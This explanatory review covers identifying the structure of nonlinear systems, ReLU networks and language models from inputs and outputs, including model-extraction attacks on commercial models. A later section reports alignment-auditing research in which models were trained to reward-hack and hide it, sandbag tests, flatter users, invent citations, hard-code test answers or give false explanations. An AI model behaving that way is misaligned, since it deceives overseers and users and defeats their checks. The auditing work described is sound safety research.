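When a nonlinear curve is in a feedback loop, changing its average slope moves the poles of the fitted transfer function but not its zeros. If the filter 1/(1 + 10s) has a curve with average slope k in its feedback path, the fit is approximately 1/(1 + k + 10s). Its pole moves from −0.2 to −0.3 as k rises from 1 to 2, so the system responds faster. The formula is approximate because the signal inside the loop is not exactly Gaussian, but it works well for small inputs.

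| Structure | Zeros | Poles |
|---|---|---|
| Single branch | Stay | Stay |
| Parallel branches | Move | Stay |
| Feedback loop with a curve in it | Stay | Move |

An investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can't detect a linear feedback loop. A nonlinearity inside it can make the loop detectable, because the strength of the feedback then depends on the input.

Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues tested the method on two electronic circuits known to contain nonlinear feedback. One behaved like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, and the other multiplied signals in its feedback path. The researchers fed in sums of many sine waves with random phases, which are close to Gaussian, and varied the input's strength and offset. The poles moved in both circuits, and the zeros of the multiplying circuit did not move. Changing the offset gave cleaner measurements than changing the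 strength, because stronger inputs added more nonlinear distortion.

The method gave the right answer for both circuits, but this was an easy test. Neither circuit was a single branch or a set of parallel branches, so the experiment couldn't show how often the method would wrongly detect feedback. For the spring circuit, the researchers also assumed there were no zeros, so only the poles could move. They warn that other structures can produce the same patterns of movement.

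Even a correct finding of feedback doesn't locate the curve. Schoukens and Tiels show that a filter with a curve in its feedback path can behave exactly like a curve with a filter in its feedback path. For example, take a system that obeys

dy/dt = u − y³

Two different devices can satisfy the nonlinear equation dy/dt = u − y³. One is an accumulator that takes in the input u and loses its contents y at the rate y³. The other subtracts dy/dt from u and takes the cube root of the result to get y. If both start from the same value, they give the same output y for every input u.

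### Bends in a ReLU network

The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each unit makes a crease where its own input is zero, since the unit contributes nothing on one side and a constant slope on the other. A linear fit averages over the pieces, but an investigator who can choose the inputs can look for the creases instead.

Networks A and B, from the second section, show how much this helps. A computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) and B computes ReLU(x1 + x2), and their fitted slopes are identical. Here are their outputs when x2 is 1:

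| x1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When x2 is 1, A's output bends at x1 = 0 and B's at x1 = −1. When x2 is 0.5, A's output still bends at 0, but B's bends at −0.5. A's bend therefore comes from a unit that receives only x1. B's bend follows the line x1 + x2 = 0, so its unit gives the two inputs equal weight.

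The change in slope across a crease gives the product of the unit's incoming weights and its outgoing weight, but not each separately, because of the harmless rescaling described in the previous section. It also doesn't show which side of the crease the unit is active on. As x passes zero, the slope of ReLU(x) goes from 0 to 1, while the slope of ReLU(−x) goes from −1 to 0. Both rise by 1, so finding the active side takes further measurements.

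Creases also contain information about depth. Suppose a second-layer unit receives network A's two units and computes ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1). Where both inputs are positive, its crease is the sloping line x1 + x2 = 1. Where x1 is negative, the first ReLU is off and the crease becomes the horizontal line x2 = 1. The crease bends at (0, 1), where it meets the crease of the unit that receives x1, and at (1, 0), where it meets the crease of the unit that receives x2. The first-layer creases stay straight at both crossings, so an observer can tell which unit comes later.

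In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that this works for networks of any depth, under three conditions. The network must be fully connected, with every unit receiving all the outputs of the previous layer. Neighbouring flat pieces must have different slopes, and the creases of any two connected units must cross somewhere. For almost all networks that meet these conditions, the creases determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every hidden unit's weights and constant, apart from renumbering and rescaling.

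The crossing condition matters because some weights have no effect on the output. If a second-layer unit is always off whenever a particular first-layer unit is on, a small change to the weight between them does not affect the output. An investigator therefore could not recover that weight from any set of queries (chosen inputs and their recorded outputs).

Smooth activation functions can also make a network identifiable. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Charles Fefferman's 1994 proof that the outputs of a network with S-shaped activation functions determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes. Deep linear networks such as C and D lack this property.

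### How far recovery has come

A proof that a network's outputs determine its weights doesn't guarantee a practical way to find those weights. Rolnick and Körding tested their method on untrained and trained networks, including some trained to classify handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three or four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had 10 units. The recovered weights were very accurate, but the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. Adding noise to the network's outputs would make the method fail.

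The method also needed a very large number of queries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) introduced a more efficient method that borrows ideas from codebreaking, and compared the two. The table also includes a 2026 result by Shen and colleagues.

| Method | Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | 10 | 10, 10 | 4.2 million |
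| Rolnick and Körding | 10 | 20, 20 | 34 million, without success |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10 | 10, 10 | 66,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10 | 20, 20 | 140,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 784 | 128 | 3 million |
| Shen and colleagues | 784 | 64, 64 | 8.4 million |

The network with two layers of 10 units has 210 weights, so Rolnick and Körding's method used about 20,000 queries per weight. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per weight on their 128-unit network, which has just over 100,000 weights. Their copy matched the original to within a few times 10⁻⁸ on every input. But they already knew the architecture, could submit any input, and received unrounded outputs computed to about 16 digits.

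Depth was a harder obstacle than the number of weights. In 2024, another group reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment recovered only the signs of the weights and assumed their sizes were already known. Before their work, attempts at complete recovery usually stalled after the third layer.

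Liu and colleagues found two causes. In deep layers, the measurements often contained too little information to determine all of a unit's weights, and creases from later layers could be mistaken for creases from the layer under study. After correcting for both, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. This is real progress on deep networks, but the networks were very narrow, and the copies were much less exact than those of shallow networks.

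In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered networks' weights without knowing their architecture in advance. They guess the width of a layer, try to recover its weights, and check whether the results are consistent. In a network whose first hidden layer had 20 units, one measure of consistency dropped by about seven orders of magnitude once the guess passed 20. They correctly found the depth and width of every network they report, including the digit reader with two hidden layers of 64 units, which took 44 minutes with the faster of their two methods.

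### When a good fit recovers the wrong weights

One can also try to recover a network by training a second network to imitate it. In theory, an imitator that matches the original on every input must contain copies of the original's units. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tried this on digit classifiers with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The largest had 512 hidden units and about 407,000 parameters. They trained imitators with four times as many hidden units as the originals, then merged the duplicate units.

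Beiser and colleagues first trained the imitators on the 60,000 images of digits used to train the original network. The imitators fitted its outputs closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but their weights did not match the original's. The average mismatch was 0.72, on a scale where 0 means two units' weights have the same proportions and 1 means they are unrelated. On pictures of clothing, which neither the original nor the imitators had seen in training, the imitators' error was about 50,000 times as large as on the digits.

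More images of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Rotating or flipping the digits didn't help much, and neither did adding noise that was as likely to brighten a pixel as to darken it. Beiser and colleagues think such noise hardly changed the hidden units' inputs because its effects cancelled out across 784 pixels. They then used noise that brightened every pixel in some images and darkened every pixel in others. With 180,000 queries, the average mismatch fell to 0.000000025.

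The successful and unsuccessful imitators had the same design, so the difference came from the inputs. Someone who had checked only the error on digits would have accepted an imitator with the wrong weights. A test on very different pictures would have shown that the imitator was wrong, even without access to the original's weights.

### The last layer of a language model

Large language models are much harder to recover. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons why the ReLU methods don't carry over. Language models take tokens, which are words or word fragments, so their inputs can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. They are also far larger, contain parts that the methods can't handle, and return outputs with limited precision.

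The final layer is an exception, because a model's outputs can reveal how many internal values the layer takes as input. The layer multiplies a list of these values by a table of weights to give a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, but the list has only a few thousand values, so the scores can't all vary independently. If a tiny model computed 100 scores from three internal values, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same three lists. Anyone who had enough lists of scores could count three independent patterns and infer that the layer's width was three.

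Carlini and colleagues used output probabilities from commercial models in this way. They found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole final layer of each for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make this harder.

For models with public weights, the estimated width was almost always within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768 but was estimated at 757. Further checks confirmed that the model's internal values varied in only 757 independent ways. The method measures how much of its width a model uses, which can be less than the full width it was designed with.

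The recovered weights are correct only up to a change of coordinates, as is the controllable and observable part of a linear system in Kalman's theory, so we can't use them to identify the network's individual internal values.

Below the final layer, much less may be recoverable. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which the signal entering a hidden layer had 64 values but varied in only eight independent ways. Of the combinations of the layer's 2,048 incoming weights, 1,792 had no effect on the output because they applied only to directions in which the signal never varied. Khilar also widened the layer without changing any output by adding a pair of units whose effects cancelled. A real model's signals might vary in many more ways, so the proportion of weight combinations with no effect could be quite different.

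Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that an investigator can exactly recover a single attention head, the simplest form of a transformer's attention step, from its responses to queries. If each token is a list of d numbers, this takes about d² queries. The proof assumes that the investigator can enter any list of numbers as a token, which users of a language model cannot do.

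In a model with several attention heads, different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, if two heads always attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions, so part of one head's contribution can be moved to the other without changing the output. Transformers normally have many heads in each layer, so identifying individual heads from inputs and outputs requires further assumptions about how they differ.

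### Comparing a fitted model with real cells

Physiologists can check a model of the brain against recordings from cells it was never fitted to, though not against the brain's true weights, which are unknown. The catfish experiments included a modest check of this kind, in which a slice of one cell's kernel resembled the response of a bipolar cell.

In a broader comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023) fitted a three-layer network to the responses of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, to natural scenes. They compared the network's hidden units with separate recordings from interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. Some units' responses closely matched those of the interneurons, although the fit had used no interneuron data. This suggests that the network carried some of the same intermediate signals as the retina. It is weaker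 evidence that the two are wired alike, since different connections can produce the same signal.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues described a much larger model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings from several mice watching videos. It predicted responses to new kinds of stimulus, such as moving dots. For one mouse, the researchers also had a detailed anatomical map of the recorded tissue. They could predict the neurons' anatomical types, features of their branches and some of their connections from the parameters the model assigned to individual neurons.

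A neuron's responses therefore contain information about its anatomy. But the researchers needed the map to learn which parameters corresponded to which anatomical features. With only the recordings, they could have fitted the same model, but they would not have known what its parameters implied about the cells.

### Weights are not yet reasons

An outsider who recovers every weight of the digit reader with two layers of 64 units has about 55,000 numbers and knows as much about the network's structure as its owner. If the network reads a badly written 4 as a 9, the outsider can use those numbers to reproduce the mistake exactly. But inspecting them doesn't show whether the network would have answered correctly if the top of the 4 had been open or the stroke thinner.

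For a network as small as B, reading the weights is almost enough to answer such questions. Larger networks are harder to read. Zhong and colleagues had access to every weight in their modular-addition networks, but later researchers still disagreed with them about which algorithms the networks used.

Recovering the weights makes new experiments possible. For example, the outsider can switch off one hidden unit in the copy, give the copy the same badly written 4, and check whether it still outputs 9.

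## Tests on systems whose insides are known

Researchers can check whether a method reveals mechanism by trying it on a system that someone already understands. When researchers tried standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip and on trained vision networks, they found real patterns but would also have drawn some wrong conclusions about structure. In tests on language models with planted secrets, investigators who relied on outputs often did as well as those who could also read internal activity, and sometimes better.

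### A computer chip in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers had already photographed the chip through a microscope, traced how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

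Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which each store one byte. Its transistors form logic gates, which form larger parts such as adders. A good method should lead an investigator towards a description like this.

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by studying animals in which it is damaged. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 all three games failed. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game, so a careless investigator might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. But these transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting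 up. The outsider with a copy of the digit reader could make the same mistake by concluding that a hidden unit is for reading 4s because switching it off corrects the misread 4.

Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors had strong, neat curves like those physiologists report for neurons in visual areas. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness, and the curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game.

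Other methods gave a mixture of right and wrong answers:

| Method | What it got right | Where it misled or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store values, invert signals or control registers | Suggested several types of transistor, when the chip has one physical type |
| Average activity in each region | Periodic activity really occurs | Rhythms that resemble brain waves are by-products of the computation |
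| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | Missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Little information about what the chip computes |

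The choice of behaviour explains these failures better than a lack of data does, because the simulation is free of noise and records everything. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, so Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up, in which many operations happen together. They think damaging transistors would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, since one could then have searched for them.

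The chip has far fewer parts than a brain, and researchers have much better access to them, so it is hard to see why these methods should be more reliable on brains. Still, a brain is very different from a chip, and a method that fails on one could work on the other.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Researchers also use trained networks as models of the brain. In Brain-Score, a public benchmark, they show the same images to a network and a monkey, then use linear regression to predict each monkey neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. This is like the fits in earlier sections, except that the inputs are the network's internal values instead of pixels.

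Some researchers have drawn conclusions about wiring from such fits. A 2019 study argued that the visual cortex needs recurrent connections, which feed activity back into a stage that has already processed it, partly because recurrent networks predicted the recordings better.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared 15 networks with recordings from macaques. Although the networks had very different designs, their scores were nearly equal in three areas along the visual pathway, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferotemporal cortex. Some networks clearly led only in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and their designers had built in known properties of that area.

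The networks might all be equally good models of the brain, or the score might distinguish poorly between them. To find out which, Han and colleagues used a network whose design they knew in place of the monkey.

The test used six networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S is recurrent, ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across patches of the image and mixing the features within each patch. Each network served in turn as the target, and all six were then tested as candidates for predicting its internal responses. There was no noise, and one candidate always had the same design as the target. That candidate had been trained from a different random start, except for MLP-Mixer, where the candidate and target were identical.

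### How the score works

Let X be a table of a candidate layer's activity, with one row per image, and let y list one target unit's responses to the same images. The regression chooses weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Han and colleagues needed the penalty because they summarised each layer with 6,862 random mixtures of its units but had only 3,200 images. Without it, the regression could fit the training images perfectly but predict badly on new ones.

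The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fit. Han and colleagues took the median score over 3,000 units in the target layer and used the score from each candidate's best layer.

The regression can combine a candidate's units in any proportions, so two layers can match perfectly without having any unit in common. In the section on equal outputs, network C's hidden units hold x1 and x2, while network D's hold x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Half the sum of D's units is x1, and half their difference is x2. Without the penalty, each layer would therefore predict the other with a correlation of 1, even though deleting the second unit has different effects in the two networks.

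To measure how well a score singles out the right design, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (m − o)/(m + o)

Here m is the matching network's score and o is the average score of the others. If m is 0.9 and o is 0.6, the index is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2. An index of zero means that the matching network scores the same as the average of the others. However, a positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification. If the matching network scores 0.80, one other network scores 0.85 and the remaining four score 0.50, the index is about 0.17, but choosing the network with the highest score would give the wrong one.

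### Finding feedback that was not there

For most target layers, the network with the highest median score was the right one, but a wrong network scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, so an investigator would have concluded that the target had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. This makes regression scores weak evidence for recurrence in the visual cortex, where the correct model might not be among the candidates.

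Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that produce similar activity in one layer also produce similar activity in another, without fitting any weights. It identified the right network for every target they tested, although some wrong networks scored nearly as high. The margin was much larger when they used every unit in the target layer instead of 3,000. Physiologists typically record from far fewer, a few hundred neurons. Centred kernel alignment doesn't distinguish C's hidden layer from D's either, because rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a layer's activity leaves the score unchanged.

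The index was also higher for photographs and pictures of objects than for textures and noise, even in early layers, where one might expect simple patterns to be enough. Some of the difference could be due to the size of the image sets, since the texture set contained only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000 each.

Neuroscientists usually want to identify a general feature, such as convolution or attention, and don't expect any candidate to match the brain exactly. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets that were not among the candidates. The regression scores of the two groups did not differ significantly for 10 target layers, and centred kernel alignment did not separate the groups for 15 layers.

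AlexNet also predicted the macaque's responses about as well as it predicted those of another AlexNet, or slightly better. Predicting the macaque's responses well is therefore not good evidence that the macaque's brain shares AlexNet's design.

These methods use the responses of thousands of internal units, so an investigator who sees only outputs would have less evidence. But the experiment used fixed sets of images, and an investigator who can choose inputs could run more targeted tests. Han and colleagues suggest creating images to which the candidate designs should respond differently. For example, one could test whether distant parts of an image affect each other's influence on a unit, much as the product term distinguished networks A and B.

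### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games are similar tests on language models. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system grading its answers, even at the expense of good answers (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human investigators found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

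Four attempts are too few to show which tools work best, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. AI agents can repeat the game as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the same model, analyse data and use tools for reading internal activity. It solved the game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42%.

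Another game used sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This isn't strong evidence for internal tools, though, because the game had ten models and only one team of investigators. Several of the more promising internal methods were also tried only after the game, when the investigators already knew which models were sandbagging.

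### Tools that use outputs and tools that look inside

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions for each behaviour by teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then using either weaker or stronger training to stop the model from confessing.

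An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked through outputs:

| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues plain text, outside the format of a conversation | 58.0% |
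| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

In these three conditions, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. Much of the gain therefore came from trying more kinds of input. These tools also require more control than an ordinary chat window gives, so they are a generous form of outputs-only access.

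Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, internal tools reduced success by three to four percentage points.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the easier document-trained version, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity into features that people can often name. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which prompted the investigator to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, the investigator succeeded in 14 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs each with text completion and prefilling, so finding the behaviour did not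 require access to internal activity.

Internal tools scored low partly because of how the investigator used them. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. When the autoencoder returned features for the format of competitive programming problems, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

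Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to give hints about a secret word, to obey an encoded instruction without revealing it, or to assume the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. When the investigators asked directly, prefilling and user sampling led to correct guesses more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but less often for the secret word. Tools that read the model's internal activity usually improved the guesses too, but by less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activity at that moment may contain little trace of the secret.

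Internal tools looked much better on the secret word in an earlier version of the experiment. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models almost entirely on the secret task, which biased their internal activity towards the secret even when it was irrelevant. The advantage disappeared after they mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation. A planted secret can therefore be easier to see inside a model than one that develops during normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own models.

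### When a model's explanation is true, false or missing

A model's answers can reveal its rule simply by describing it, so a fair comparison has to control these descriptions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 small language models. Each had learned to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, with a randomly chosen decision tree that used between one and four of ten listed facts. One third of the models were also trained to give the true rule as their explanation, one third were trained to give a false rule based on other facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their answers.

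An AI investigator saw ten cases with the model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. Sometimes it also received the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, give or take about two points.

| What the investigator had besides the ten answers | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
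|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Slopes of the answer with respect to each fact | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of the slopes | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when they were true, but made the predictions slightly worse when they were false. With false explanations, the methods based on slopes did best. Most other internal tools made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly distinguished the facts from one another, while the slopes showed whether a fact affected the decision.

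The study also included a simple program that used only the ten answers. It searched for decision trees consistent with them and predicted each new case by a vote among those trees. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, close to the slope methods and better than the autoencoder. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as looking inside the model, but outside an experiment, nobody would know in advance that a model was following a small decision tree.

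Zhong and colleagues give a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Suppose an ideal investigator makes the best possible prediction from the information available. Adding the tool's output raises its accuracy by an amount that satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the investigator already knows. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the answers and explanations already determine what the model will do, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. The gain can't be negative, because an ideal investigator can ignore a useless tool. So when internal tools reduced success in AuditBench, the cause must have been how the investigator used them.

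The investigator had ten random cases and could not choose its own. With four facts in the tree, the methods in the table scored 57% to 61%, not far above guessing. Choosing the cases, for example to change one fact at a time, might have helped considerably, but the experiment did not test this.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared tools for examining a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses from language models, changed parts of the prompts, and measured whether the behaviour changed. These measurements gave them a known answer for each change, but not the mechanism behind it.

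In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random whole number below "max" and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers could therefore establish from outputs alone that the names caused the error.

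They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools for reading the original model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, and the result was the same when models from other companies made the predictions.

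The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely included a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output contained an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect. A researcher can see that the names "max" and "min" are active inside a model without learning whether the answer depends on them.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors alter the prompt or the model's internal activity, because that could have given them the answer directly. The result therefore applies only to reading internal activity. Anyone who can query the model can make the change to the prompt and see what happens, which is more reliable than predicting the outcome with any of these tools.

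### Many explanations of one small network

Investigators in these experiments might have failed because the models were large or the tools were poor. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided both problems by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

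The researchers asked how the network did this and applied two common standards for a good explanation. Under the first, they find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is deleted, and interpret each of its units as a logic gate. Under the second, they start with an algorithm and look for units that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they take a unit's value from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

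The network contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly, averaging about 536 valid interpretations each. With the algorithm-first approach, the researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network. These were all explanations of a single network with known weights, whereas Prinz and colleagues simulated different stomach circuits that had similar outputs.

A smaller network, E, shows how this can happen. It adds the outputs of two routes, P and Q, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5:

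P = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Q = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Inputs | P | Q | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route P checks whether at least one input is 1 and then cancels the result if both are. Route Q checks whether either input is larger than the other. If we delete either route, the network still gives the right answer in all four cases, so each route counts as a perfect circuit and supports a different account of how the network works.

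There are 15 ways to keep at least one of the four hidden units, and six of them give perfect circuits. Four of those six are a complete route plus one or two unnecessary units, so a large count of circuits can exaggerate the number of distinct explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their networks.

Individual units can be ambiguous as well. The first unit in P has values of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four pairs of inputs. It computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as true, but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both interpretations fit the rest of network E, because the units in Q already contain enough information to determine the answer.

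As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median under the algorithm-first approach rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left fewer spare units, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

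Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these networks and that the problem might be less severe in them, but they see no reason to assume so.

### What full access settles

Full access removes the kinds of ambiguity described in earlier sections. Someone with network E's weights knows that it has four hidden units and exactly how they connect, which its outputs on four pairs of inputs could not establish. The remaining disagreement is about how to summarise those units so that a person can understand them.

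More demanding tests can settle some of it. If both inputs are 0.5, P gives 1 and Q gives 0, so the whole network outputs 1, but with P deleted it outputs 0. Q therefore reproduces the network on the four original pairs of inputs but not on this one, and an account that includes only Q is incomplete. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar, stricter standard that also requires an explanation to justify whatever it leaves out.

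They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. The same attitude would be reasonable for network E if its inputs were always 0 or 1 and nobody intended to modify it. But an engineer who planned to delete two units to save memory would need to know about both routes. Deleting both of Q's units would leave all four answers unchanged, but deleting one unit from each route would make at least one answer wrong.

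## Linear approximations computed inside trained networks

Researchers who have a network's weights can calculate linear approximations directly, without fitting a line to recorded outputs. They use "linear" for at least three things: a single fit over a distribution of inputs, a fit that holds near one input, and an exact rewriting that holds only at one input.

### Three linear versions of one curve

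Many recent language models use a smooth relative of the ReLU called Swish:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying x by its sigmoid passes a larger share of x as x increases. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so the output is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762.

A global fit is the best linear approximation over a whole distribution of inputs. For Swish, if x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the fit is 0.207 + 0.5x, where 0.5 is the average slope of Swish over that distribution.

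A local fit is the tangent at one input. At x = 2 the slope is 1.091, so the tangent is 1.762 + 1.091(x − 2).

A frozen map fixes the gate at the value it had for one input. With the gate fixed at 0.881, Swish becomes 0.881x.

| | x = 2 | x = 2.1 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 1.762 | 1.871 | −0.238 |
| Global fit | 1.207 | 1.257 | −0.793 |
| Local fit at 2 | 1.762 | 1.871 | −2.602 |
| Frozen map at 2 | 1.762 | 1.850 | −1.762 |

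The global fit is moderately wrong everywhere in the table. The local fit is excellent near x = 2 and very poor at x = −2. The frozen map is exact at x = 2, but at x = 2.1 its error is 0.02, about a hundred times the local fit's, because it leaves out the fact that raising x also opens the gate wider.

Given enough inputs, an outsider can obtain a global fit from the outputs alone. They can also obtain a local fit from inputs to outputs by nudging each input and recording the change. Near (1, −0.5), for example, three queries are enough to find that network A from the second section has slopes of 1 and 0, while network B has slopes of 1 and 1. Someone typing words into a chat window can't nudge the inputs this way. A local fit between two internal layers requires access to internal activity.

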